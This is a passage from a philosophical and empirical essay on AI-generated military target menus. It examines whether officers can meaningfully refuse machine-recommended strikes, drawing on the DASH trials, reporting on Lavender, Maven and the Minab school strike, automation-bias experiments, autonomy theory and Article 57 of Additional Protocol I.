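In the third trial, DASH-3, American, Canadian and British operators planned for a wider range of problems, including moving aircraft to new bases and long-range strikes. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people took about 19 minutes to generate plans, of which 48 per cent were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

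The 97 per cent comes from a single tool, whose developers had carefully prepared the data and rewritten the briefing material so that the tool could process both, Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, told Breaking Defense for *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. He also said that the organisers had deliberately put the operators under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One operator was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. So 48 per cent is probably a poor estimate of what experienced staff would achieve on a familiar task. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and drawing up plans was only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of the process.

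Even so, the software may have widened the range of plans considerably. Ohlund gave the example of a bomber that could approach from several directions. The routes differ in kind, because each carries its own risks and needs its own support, such as refuelling or jamming. A staff with 19 minutes might find only one or two of them. He added that having many plans keeps options open as the situation changes. Thirty launchers give the same benefit to a commander who might lose one.

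The number of plans does not show how many kinds of plan there were. The 6,000 solutions come to about 300 for each problem. Suppose those 300 combined three types of aircraft, five types of weapon and twenty take-off times a minute apart. If the differences in take-off time are unimportant, the plans fall into only 15 kinds. Some of the 15 might use more fuel and expose the crew to more danger than another kind while achieving nothing extra, so no reasonable officer would choose them. The commander might end up with four or five eligible kinds of plan, which could still be more than his staff would have given him.

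He could not have examined 300 plans anyway. An officer who had to settle 20 problems in an hour would have three minutes for each, or 0.6 seconds per plan. Something would have to shorten the list before he saw it, and if another program did so, his range would depend on which plans it kept. It might keep ten that differ only in their take-off times and drop the one unusual approach that his staff would have thought of.

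A better test would compare the plans that the software and the staff produced for the same problems. Experienced officers who did not know the source of each plan could discard the unworkable ones and sort the rest into kinds. The Air Force could then count how many kinds the software and the staff had each produced, and check whether the staff had produced any that the software had not. It would have to count only the plans an operator would have time to look at.

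But the operators were not confined to the software's plans. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and gave her a starting point to build on. An operator who can change the route or the weapon has options that are not on the software's list. How many depends on whether she can think of changes the software did not suggest, and on how much of the saved time her commander lets her spend on them.

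The DASH-2 tools looked for the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified, so they did not widen the choice of targets. The choice of plan can still matter greatly, since a smaller bomb or a later hour might spare the people in a nearby house. But if an earlier filter had left a radar off the target list, 6,000 plans for striking the launchers would not have made the radar an option.

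## Whether being able to refuse is enough

A commander whose screen shows only one launcher can still decline to strike it, so a defender of short menus might say that every officer has at least two options. Refusing to strike also differs more from striking a launcher than striking a radar does. The choice of target changes the effect on an air-defence brigade, but the choice to strike at all may determine whether anyone dies. If variety matters more than number, as Raz thought, a choice between approving and rejecting seems to offer about as much variety as two options can.

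This reply fits several of the accounts already discussed. The commander keeps what Enoch calls sovereignty over the strike, and on Hurka's account he determines something important, because by striking he rules out sparing the crew. If options are counted by kind, thirty similar launchers count as one, just as a single radar does. Counting this way therefore gives an army that accepts a menu of thirty such launchers no reason to object to a menu of one radar, provided the commander can reject either.

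But the reply assumes that the commander really can refuse. Raz's pianist could also refuse, but he would lose his fingers, and Raz did not think that this gave him an adequate range of options. The commander needs a refusal option, meaning the option to reject every target offered with consequences he can bear, and a button marked "reject" doesn't guarantee that he has one.

### What makes refusal a real option

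An officer can press "reject" as quickly as "accept", but he needs longer to find out whether he should refuse. If he rejects a target without looking at it, he shows no more judgement than if he had approved it without looking.

Extra time also helps only if he has something to examine. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the Pentagon's Project Maven, gives an early example in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). Microsoft found it too hard to train its algorithm to recognise finer categories, so it settled for two, people and vehicles. An officer who saw only the label "person" could not refuse on the ground that the person was a child. Manson stresses that the algorithms have since improved.

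Refusal must also have bearable consequences. If the infantry's helicopters are due to fly at dawn, a commander who rejects the only launcher on his screen may lose their crews. He is then like the Hounded Woman, who could stop running at any time but would risk being killed. He lacks a good alternative even though the enemy, not the software, created the danger. His army could give him one by delaying the flight or keeping a jamming aircraft ready.

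The consequences of refusing may also get worse the more often an officer does it. Suppose he reviews fifty targets a day and one in ten is a mistake. If he catches every mistake, he will reject about twenty-five targets in a five-day week. A superior who compares officers by the number of targets they approve will rank him below a colleague who never rejects anything. He may therefore be free to refuse a target today but know that he can't keep refusing them.

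An army could check whether its officers' power to refuse is effective by comparing how often they reject targets with how often the system is wrong. If 10 per cent of the targets on a list are mistakes and officers reject only 1 per cent of the list, at least nine in ten of the mistakes get past them, even if every rejection is correct. The comparison would not show whether the officers lacked time, feared the consequences or trusted the software too much.

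Finally, the officer needs something to do after he refuses. He might ask for another target, send a drone to look again, or wait. If his orders require a strike within the hour and he has no other way to find a target, refusing means failing at his task. That may still be the right choice, and some officers would make it, but it is much harder than rejecting a target when another is available.

### Refusing until something better appears

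When each refusal brings up another target, as at level 4 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the commander has many more than two options. Suppose the software shows him, one at a time and in order of score, the twenty-two targets that passed its classifier. If he spends fifteen minutes on each, he could examine twenty-four in six hours. He could therefore see the whole list by rejecting one target after another, and seeing only one at a time would hardly limit him.

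The order of the list matters, however. The twenty launchers have the highest scores, so the officer reaches the command vehicle only after rejecting all of them. That takes five hours and leaves him one hour to examine the vehicle and carry out the strike. If he had two hours in total, he could examine only eight launchers. An officer with *T* minutes who spends *d* minutes on each target can examine at most *T*/*d* of them, and nearly identical targets at the top of the list can use up all of his time.

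He also has to reject each target before he knows what will replace it. By the time he has seen enough targets to prefer the third launcher, it may have driven away. And his record shows twenty refusals in a row, which will look bad to a superior who doesn't know why he refused.

A second button, "show a different kind", would let him reach the command vehicle after one refusal instead of twenty, even though the screen would still show one target at a time from the same list. So how much an officer can do by refusing depends less on the number of targets on the screen than on what the machine shows him next.

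### Lavender and the twenty-second check

Reports from the war in Gaza describe officers who could reject a machine's targets but rarely had reason to. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’*, published in +972 Magazine, described an Israeli system of that name. Unnamed sources told him that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and as potential bombing targets. Early in the war, they said, officers could adopt its lists without thoroughly checking why it had marked someone or examining the raw intelligence. The officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, although the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

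One source, whom the magazine calls B., said that he eventually checked only that the target was a man, which he could tell from the person's voice. The news site Common Dreams quotes him as saying he had "zero added value as a human", apart from being a stamp of approval. Even with his approval, someone still had to examine the collateral damage, meaning the expected harm to civilians and their property.

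By B.'s account, he could reject a target if he heard a woman's voice, because it would show that the machine had made a mistake. He looked for no other kind of mistake. Lavender identified suspects partly by their phones, and the sources acknowledged that a suspect might have given his phone to his son. The son would also have a man's voice, so B. could have rejected him only by checking who was using the phone, which was not part of the routine he describes.

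B. may not have been short of time. He said he checked dozens of targets every day, and at 20 seconds each, sixty targets take 20 minutes. Unless other duties filled the rest of his shift, he could have spent several minutes on each one. The pressure to approve may have mattered more. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* repeats what another source told the Guardian, "We were constantly being pressured: 'bring us more targets.'" With a 10 per cent error rate, sixty targets would include about six mistakes. An officer who rejected those six every day would have been doing his job well, but might have displeased superiors who wanted more targets.

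The Israeli military rejects much of this account. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the "system" in the reports as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it had confirmed as eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of expected civilian harm for each.

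Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the IDF's and B.'s accounts partly compatible. Both describe software that brings together information about suspected militants, and they disagree mainly about what people did next. Officers under pressure can skip an independent examination even when a directive requires it. So the IDF's account of its rules and B.'s account of his own work could both be accurate, though B.'s does not show what analysts did across the whole army.

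Later evidence also counts against the claim about seconds. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Washington Post reporting from December 2024 and concludes that early reports of officers having only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong, and that the way the army used Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had accepted. Human Rights Watch (2024) is more critical of the technology. It found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, but this finding doesn't show how long anyone spent checking. Outsiders can't fully assess such claims without access to the military's systems, as RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out. The figures of 37,000 people, 20 seconds and 10 per cent therefore remain claims by unnamed sources.

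If Kahn and colleagues are right, the commanders had a larger part in these decisions than B.'s account suggests. Someone who knows that a list is wrong one time in ten and tells his officers to use it has decided to accept those mistakes. B. might then have decided very little himself, while his superiors set a policy that determined what happened to people whose names they never saw.

### Accepting targets in Maven

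Similar questions about time apply to the United States military's Maven Smart System. According to Manson's reporting in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 afterwards.

How long someone has to refuse a target depends on how many people review the targets and what else they have to do, so we can't infer much from the system's capacity alone. One person approving 5,000 targets in 24 hours would have about 17 seconds for each. But the military has more than 25,000 Maven accounts, so no single person has to approve them all. If a hundred officers shared the work, each would review fifty targets and have nearly ten minutes per target in an eight-hour shift.

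Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which builds Maven, said in a Bloomberg interview broadcast by Democracy Now! that planning about a thousand targets for the second Gulf War had taken 50 to 100 people six months. In the Iran war, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If that person worked twelve hours a day, they spent an average of roughly five minutes on each target. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and planning a strike isn't the same as approving it, so the figure is better evidence of what Palantir considers impressive than of what officers actually do.

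Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea of why the machine had picked them. He could presumably have clicked something else, and he may have been right every time, since a good system would give its users many correct targets in a row. But he would probably have kept accepting them if they had become worse, because he couldn't see the reasons for them.

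US Central Command ran the operation against Iran. Its leader, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that its AI systems helped staff process vast amounts of information quickly, while humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) reports. His statement is compatible with everything Manson describes. The targeter had authority over each click, but Manson's concern is that people are losing the ability to check what they approve.

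Her example involves one soldier, and it isn't clear how common his habit is. We can't infer it from the size of the Iran campaign either. The United States announced it had struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but Manson says AI was not solely responsible. Planners may also have examined many of those targets at length before the war began.

### What people do once a recommendation appears

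Experiments give some idea of whether the targeter's habit is unusual. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) describes an early test of three designs of route-planning software with 30 airline pilots. The researchers asked the pilots to think aloud while changing a route during a flight. The first design let pilots sketch routes themselves and see the consequences. The second could also search for a route that met limits the pilot had set. The third could do both and also proposed a route without being asked.

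Pilots who received a proposed route tended to explore fewer alternatives because they already had an answer in front of them, and they were more likely to accept a poor route when the software proposed it. Yet they could still sketch any route they liked, and their software gave them the most ways to find one. The experiment is more than thirty years old and did not involve choosing whom to kill, but it shows that people may not look for all the options they have.

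Kahn and colleagues ran their experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. These people were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After answering, they usually received advice that they were told came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. They also varied whether participants were told that the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested.

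In the easier trials with AI advice, the cadets followed a wrong recommendation 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These percentages are low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at the easier trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and sex, they estimated 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

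The cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public, which is hardly better than guessing between two answers. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little reason to reject advice about them. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found a difference, so skill at this task may not be the whole explanation. They suggest that military training and experience with AI helped, but they don't claim to have proved it.

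The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when they heard that their adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they heard that it was still being tested. The public changed theirs at nearly the same rate either way. This is encouraging for those who think being able to refuse is enough, because it suggests that officers can learn to refuse more often when they have more reason to.

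Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets failed to follow correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, but these figures may overstate how often people rejected good advice. Each cadet had five easier trials, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 such trials. The percentages are based on 516, which is close enough to suggest that they include trials in which a cadet already agreed with the AI and had no answer to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep their first answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI.

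Rejecting a machine's output can also be disastrous. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it and fired on their own mistaken judgement. Being able to overrule a system is therefore different from being able to refuse a strike, and it protects civilians only if the person is more likely than the system to be right.

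The West Point experiment also made refusal easier than it would be with a target menu. The participants had already given an answer before they saw the advice, so they could reject it by keeping their first answer, and nobody penalised them for doing so. An officer who opens a menu usually sees the software's suggestions before he has formed a view. The experiment also allowed only two answers, so a cadet who rejected "enemy" was left with "friendly", whereas an officer who rejects a launcher still doesn't know what to strike instead.

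For similar reasons, the experiment could not measure what happens when people fail to act because a system has not alerted them. This is the mistake a short menu is most likely to cause, since the commander cannot tell from the screen that a radar is missing. An army could reduce the risk by asking officers to write down what they would strike, or what kind of target they need, before they see the menu, so that they have something to compare it with.

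None of these studies varied the number or variety of targets in a decision to kill. Layton and colleagues varied how much the software proposed, but it was proposing flight routes. The West Point participants always chose between two identifications, and the cadets who played drone operators for Salatino and colleagues could always attack or hold fire. These studies can therefore show how people respond to advice, but not how the number or variety of options affects their willingness to refuse it.

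Researchers could test whether the number of options affects how often officers refuse them all. They could give officers the same simulated mission with one, three or ten targets on the screen, leave the safest target off every list, and count how often officers rejected the whole list and asked for something else. If a long list of similar launchers made officers less likely to ask, it would be worse than a single launcher, because it would make them feel that they had already considered the alternatives.

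### Minab and the warnings that people ignored

Even officers who have been warned about a target may approve it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and American intelligence databases still listed it as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces.

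By mid-October 2026 the Pentagon had not released its investigation, so most of what the public knows about its decisions comes from unnamed people. Three sources told CNN that repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence had been ignored for the sake of "expediency", although the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* repeats their account. If it is accurate, somebody could have held back the target and asked for a fresh look because the record was old, without knowing that the target was a school. Satellite pictures showed walls, separate entrances and a playground.

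An analyst had also noticed changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, says nobody ever saw the note. The people preparing the strike therefore could not have used it as a reason to reject the target. The alerts about old intelligence were a more realistic reason for them to refuse.

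Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared new satellite pictures with old ones. This seems to conflict with CNN's account of repeated warnings, but both could be true if the alerts applied to so many targets that reviewers came to treat them as routine.

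It is also unclear how easily anyone could have acted on the alerts. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarises a Bloomberg report in which officials said that the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalise targets. They also pointed to cuts in the staff who work on protecting civilians. If nobody was free to re-verify the record, or there was no time to do it before the assault, then nobody could have acted on the alert. But the word "expediency" suggests that people could have checked the record and chose to save time instead.

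If the planners could have checked, Minab would show that having enough options does not ensure a careful decision, though the decision could still have been their own. A planner who reads and understands the alert but dismisses it because he is in a hurry has made a choice. That choice is more fully his than it would have been without the alert, and he is easier to blame for it.

Another planner might have stopped noticing the alerts, or assumed that the software would catch any serious problem. Officials cited by Bloomberg said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. This second planner had the same options as his colleague, but he never really considered refusing. He fails to meet the psychological conditions of autonomy, so having enough options would not even make the decision his own.

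How much AI contributed is still disputed. In March, Central Command declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI played a role, because the investigation was still open. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, suggested roughly 1,000 targets within Maven on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site, while retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

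These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Maven could have recommended the site because a database wrongly listed it as military, and a person could then have approved it. For the question of refusal, what that person saw and had time to do matters more than whether a person or a program first put the site on the target list. The legal duty to cancel an attack on a civilian building is of little use if nobody checks what the building is.

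A longer list of targets would not have helped with this, because ten more military sites would have given a planner other things to strike but no further reason to doubt this one. It might have helped more if the platform had blocked approval of any target with an old record until someone re-verified it or signed a reason for not doing so. Skipping the check would then have been a deliberate decision, though people in a hurry could still have made it.

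According to a source in Bloomberg's report, Palantir has since built tools that recheck the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies people may have missed. Such tools could give officers better grounds for refusing a target. They could also encourage the reliance the officials described, if staff take the absence of a warning to mean that someone has checked.

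## When most of the options are wrong or unlawful

An officer who finds that a target is a school has to reject it. If he finds something just as bad about every target on his list except one, he has only one he could decently strike, however long the list is. Sen objected that three dreadful options give a person less freedom than three good ones, but he mainly had in mind options that are dreadful for the chooser, and striking a school is dreadful for other people. Whether such an option adds to an officer's range depends on how autonomy is connected to the good, a question on which Raz had firm views.

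### Raz's forced choice

In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz claims that autonomy is valuable only when a person uses it to pursue something good, and that the only options it requires are morally acceptable ones. If a government removed every opportunity to commit fraud, nobody's range of options would become less adequate. Raz does not consider this a strict view of morality, because he believes there are many very different acceptable ways to live, so people who kept to them would still have plenty to choose from.

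To show that bad options can't make up for a shortage of good ones, Raz describes a man who can avoid a certain job only by committing murder. The two options are very different, but Raz concludes that the man's choice is forced, because he can't act morally without taking the job. His position is much like that of the Hounded Woman, who has to keep running to stay alive.

Raz adds that the man is still a moral agent and fully responsible for what he does, but that he lacks personal autonomy, meaning control over the course of his own life.

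Raz supports his claim about value by comparing wrongdoers. He thinks that doing wrong autonomously makes a person worse, whereas it would count in his favour if autonomy were good whatever people used it for. Someone whose chosen career foreseeably leads him to murder is worse than someone who murders on a sudden temptation. Similarly, if an officer compares ten launchers and picks the one beside a school to frighten the town, his careful comparison makes the act worse than if he had hit the same launcher through carelessness.

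### Two problems for target menus

Suppose a commander's list of targets has a launcher in a field, a launcher in a school playground, a command post under a working hospital and a fuel depot beside a refugee camp. Given what he knows, only the first would be permissible to strike. The infantry's helicopters fly at dawn, so striking nothing would also be wrong. By Raz's reasoning, morality forces his choice. A ruthless officer with the same list would feel free to pick any of the four, so the conscientious commander seems to have less say in his own decision.

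That seems the wrong way round. Part of the answer is that a job takes up years of a person's life, while the commander has made one forced decision and can still have an autonomous life. Colburn would also deny that the decision was involuntary, since he doesn't count an alternative as unacceptable for moral reasons.

But a better answer depends on who ruled out the other targets. Suppose the commander has a colleague whose software dropped the playground, the hospital and the camp and showed him only the launcher in the field. Both strike the launcher, the only target they could morally strike, but only the commander worked that out himself. He looked at the playground and decided against it, so his judgement is part of the reason the school is still standing. His colleague made no such decision.

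The officer's motive also matters, because he may spare the hospital only for fear of a court martial. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall considers a person who threatens to harm you unless you stop assaulting a stranger. Wall says this person is enforcing morality, not subjecting you to his will, but allows that even a fully justified threat can mean you don't act on your own will. The threat of a court martial doesn't raise this problem for an officer who would have spared the hospital anyway.

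Software can still remove hospitals from a target list before officers see it. Armies keep lists of sites that nobody may strike, and a commander loses no option he should want when a program removes such a site from the target list. Raz's claim that only acceptable options matter explains why.

The harder cases require people to judge whether a strike would be wrong. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that decision-support systems may turn these judgements into arithmetic. She is a legal scholar writing for a commission on military AI that the Dutch government set up. One of her examples is the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, a threshold of expected civilian casualties that armies have used when deciding how to handle a strike.

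Suppose the cutoff is five civilian deaths and the software hides every target above it. The commander will not see a depot whose loss might end the fighting in the district, because striking it would probably kill six civilians, even though that strike might have been justifiable. He will see a single supply truck whose destruction would probably kill four. Striking the truck is almost certainly unjustifiable, but he could take its presence on the list to mean that someone has already decided it is acceptable. Dorsey accepts that such software can also help protect civilians, and a program that displayed the four expected deaths prominently might do so here.

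The other problem comes from Raz's claim that autonomous wrongdoing has no value. If he is right, adding wrongful killings to a menu contributes nothing of value, however varied they are. This would matter less if most killings of enemy soldiers were permissible. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer defended the traditional view that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill each other, whichever side started the war. On that view, a commander with forty lawful military targets might have forty acceptable options.

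Jeff McMahan rejects this equality in *Killing in War* (2009), arguing that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause generally do wrong when they kill people who are justly defending themselves. If he is right, an officer on the unjust side could have forty lawful targets and be morally permitted to strike none of them. His only acceptable choice would be to refuse, and adding more targets to the list would not change that. No software could correct for this, because the law of war applies equally to both sides and a list of lawful targets looks the same whichever side is in the right.

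Even on Walzer's view, destroying a launcher is an odd example of pursuing the good. A military officer's work consists largely of frustrating other people's plans, and Mill said that the only freedom worth the name is the freedom to pursue our own good without depriving others of theirs. Wall replies that a police officer may find his good in frustrating the plans of criminals, and that his freedom certainly deserves the name. Whether the military officer's freedom deserves it therefore depends on whether the plans he frustrates ought to be frustrated. An enemy brigade's plan to shoot down helicopters may meet that test, but the plans of the people in a nearby farmhouse do not.

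### Gauguin and the pebbles

Wall agrees with only part of what Raz says about bad options. He first separates worthless options from immoral ones. Someone who spends his days splitting pebbles on a beach harms nobody, and Wall largely accepts Raz's view that such a life gains nothing from being autonomous. But the option may still have value, because a person who considers it and deliberately chooses a better life may be more autonomous than one who never had it. This follows from Hurka's idea that choosers also determine what they do not do.

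Wall doesn't think this gives anyone much reason to supply worthless options, since people already have plenty of chances to choose badly. The same goes for target menus, though there might be a practical reason to include a few false targets. Airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray pictures to keep their staff alert, and an army could likewise add targets that officers ought to reject, provided that approving one could never lead to a strike. This would test officers' attention, but it would not give them more to choose from.

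Wall's example of an immoral option comes from Bernard Williams's essay "Moral Luck", in which the painter Paul Gauguin abandons his family and goes to Polynesia to paint. Williams did not intend the portrait as accurate history. Wall thinks losing the chance to leave would have made Gauguin's range of options less adequate, because he had already put so much of himself into his art that painting was probably a vital option for him, as farming was for the family farmer. If autonomy required only morally acceptable options, that loss would not have affected the adequacy of his range.

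Wall's argument depends on the difference between pursuing something bad and pursuing something good in a bad way. Great painting is good even if the painter treats his family badly to do it. So Raz could be right that autonomy is valuable only in pursuit of the good and still be wrong that immoral options never matter. Wall grants that Gauguin's life would have gone better if he could have painted the same pictures without leaving anyone.

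Williams thought that Gauguin's decision could be justified only if he succeeded as a painter, which depended partly on luck, and that even then he could not justify it to the people he had let down. Wall agrees that leaving might have been the right decision although it was morally wrong. But it is enough for his argument that leaving could have made Gauguin's own life better, even if he should have stayed. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* likewise concludes that Raz goes too far in saying that bad options make no difference to the value of autonomy.

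A commander who destroys the launcher beside the farmhouse to save the helicopter crews is also pursuing something good in a way that may be wrong. If Wall is right, the launcher could still add to his range of options even if striking it would be wrong. But that doesn't mean anyone should put it on his menu. Wall distinguishes having an interest in an option from having a claim to it, and he says nobody has a claim to an option that involves treating others wrongly. Gauguin might benefit from being able to leave his family, but they would not owe him their consent.

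The commander's interest is also much weaker than Gauguin's, because although he may have built his life around being an officer, striking this launcher is not central to that life. So the Gauguin example is a good objection to Raz, but it gives an army little reason to offer its officers more wrongful options.

### Answering for a choice among bad options

Another reply to Raz is that the officer's range of options matters because it affects what he has to answer for, whether or not it affects his own good. Scanlon's account already connects responsibility with the conditions under which someone chose. Two people can both be fully responsible and have different things to answer for, so this reply is consistent with Raz's example, in which the man who can avoid the job only by murder has a terrible range of options and is still fully responsible.

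Suppose two commanders strike the same launcher and kill the same family. The first commander's menu also included a radar in an empty field, and destroying it would have protected the helicopters just as well. He has to explain why he chose a strike that killed people when another would have killed nobody. The second commander never saw the radar. He has to explain instead why he thought saving the helicopter crews justified the deaths, and perhaps he can. Having the radar as an option changed the first commander's responsibility, even though he didn't strike it and the option didn't make his life any better.

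On this view, a longer list of options is better only if the additions change what the officer could have done for the people at risk, as the radar does. But adding the radar also makes the officer easier to blame if he ignores it. An officer might therefore prefer a short list, since nobody can easily blame him for passing over a target he never saw, but his army has good reason not to protect him in this way.

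In his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, Williams invented a case in which all the options are terrible and someone else has drawn up the list. Jim, who is on a botanical expedition, arrives in a small South American town where an army captain is about to have twenty captives shot. The captain offers Jim, as a guest's privilege, the chance to shoot one of them himself, in which case the others will go free. If Jim declines, Pedro, one of the captain's men, will shoot all twenty. Jim considers seizing a gun, but this would clearly fail. The captives beg him to accept the offer.

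A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare, would say that Jim obviously should shoot, because one death is better than twenty. Williams thought that Jim probably should, but he didn't think it was obvious. For utilitarians, only the number of deaths matters in the captain's offer, but Williams thought it also mattered whether Jim or Pedro did the killing.

Suppose the captain also lets Jim choose which of the twenty to shoot. Jim now has twenty-one options instead of two, but he seems to have gained no control worth having. He has instead gained something like the burden that Scanlon thought Sophie would have been better without. The captain is responsible for leaving Jim no better option, though Jim is still responsible for what he does with the offer.

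The people who draw up a target menu are on the commander's own side and usually mean well, but they still bear some responsibility for the alternatives he has. If a developer sets a threshold without ever checking what it excludes, and it excludes the only safe target, the developer's conduct partly explains the family's deaths.

Another difference is that Williams could rule out Jim's other options by saying that they would fail, but leaving an option off a target menu doesn't mean that it would fail. A commander who sees only the launcher beside the farmhouse may agonise over whether to sacrifice the family or the helicopter crews without checking whether he, like Jim, has no better option. An analyst could have found him the radar in twenty minutes.

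### What the law requires

The law of war also restricts which targets an officer may choose. Its most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57, on precautions in attack, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm.

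They must also respect the rule of proportionality, which, in the wording Dorsey quotes, forbids civilian harm that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule compares the harm from an attack with the advantage of the same attack. A separate rule, Article 57(3), applies when a commander can choose between several military targets that offer a similar advantage. It requires him to select the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least.

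The difference matters when a target is missing. Suppose there are three targets, each with a military value scored from 0 to 100, and that the expected deaths from attacking any one of them would not be excessive.

| Target | Military value | Expected civilian deaths | On the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher beside a farmhouse | 90 | 4 | Yes |
| Launcher beside a workshop | 89 | 2 | Yes |
| Radar in an empty field | 87 | 0 | No |

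The commander compares the two launchers, finds them about equally valuable, and chooses the one beside the workshop. As far as he can tell, Article 57(3) requires this choice. If the radar had been on the screen, the same rule would have forbidden him to strike either launcher, provided that 87 is close enough to 89 to count as similar. The proportionality test doesn't reveal the mistake, because the strike beside the workshop passes it whether or not the radar is listed.

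Nor can the mistake ever run in the other direction. Let *S* be all the available targets of similar value, let *M* be those on the menu, and let *h* be the expected harm to civilians from striking a target. If every target in *M* is also in *S*, then

min *h* over *M* ≥ min *h* over *S*.

If a commander always picks the target on the machine's list that is safest for civilians, removing targets from the list can't save civilian lives and may lead to more deaths, because the safest target available may be among those removed. Real commanders don't always pick the safest target, so removing a dangerous one could still help in practice.

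The software could produce this menu even if it took civilian deaths into account. Suppose it subtracts half a point from a target's military value for each expected death. The launcher beside the farmhouse then scores 90 − 2 = 88, the one beside the workshop scores 89 − 1 = 88, and the radar stays at 87. If the screen has room for only two targets, the radar is left off. It would appear if the penalty were more than three quarters of a point per death.

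Under Article 57(3), if the targets offer a similar military advantage, the one chosen must be the one whose attack is expected to endanger civilians least. A program that instead treats danger to civilians as a penalty in a single score can let a tiny extra military advantage outweigh several lives, even when the targets would count as similar under the treaty. The treaty doesn't define how close two advantages have to be, so someone has to judge that. It seems better for the commander to do so than for the software to apply a preset number without his knowledge.

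Article 57(3) can also reduce an officer's options as his information improves. Suppose his list contains three launchers of equal military value, and attacking any of them would put civilians in equal danger. He may lawfully choose any of the three. If a radar of similar value in an empty field is then added to the list, he may lawfully choose only the radar. The addition has reduced his lawful choices from three to one, but it has improved his decision and may have saved several people.

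Adding options to a list of killings can change which one the officer is permitted to carry out, and the people near the launchers have every reason to want that. This answers the worry that a longer list adds nothing, though the added options may do nothing for the officer's autonomy and might even leave him with less to decide.

### Targets the commander never saw

The duty in Article 57(3) applies only when a choice is possible. The treaty doesn't spell out what that means, but the more sensible reading is that the commander could choose between the workshop and the radar if he could feasibly have found out about the radar in time. On that reading, the rule applies to his option set and not only to the menu. A lawyer could argue that he had no choice because he didn't know about the radar, but then an army could reduce its officers' legal duties by shortening their menus, which would defeat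 the purpose of the rule.

The commander's own legal position depends largely on what he knew or should have known. In the Galić case (2003), the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia assessed proportionality by asking what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. A commander who had ten minutes and no reason to suspect that anything was missing would probably pass this test, but one who knew that the software often omitted radars, and had an analyst free, might not.

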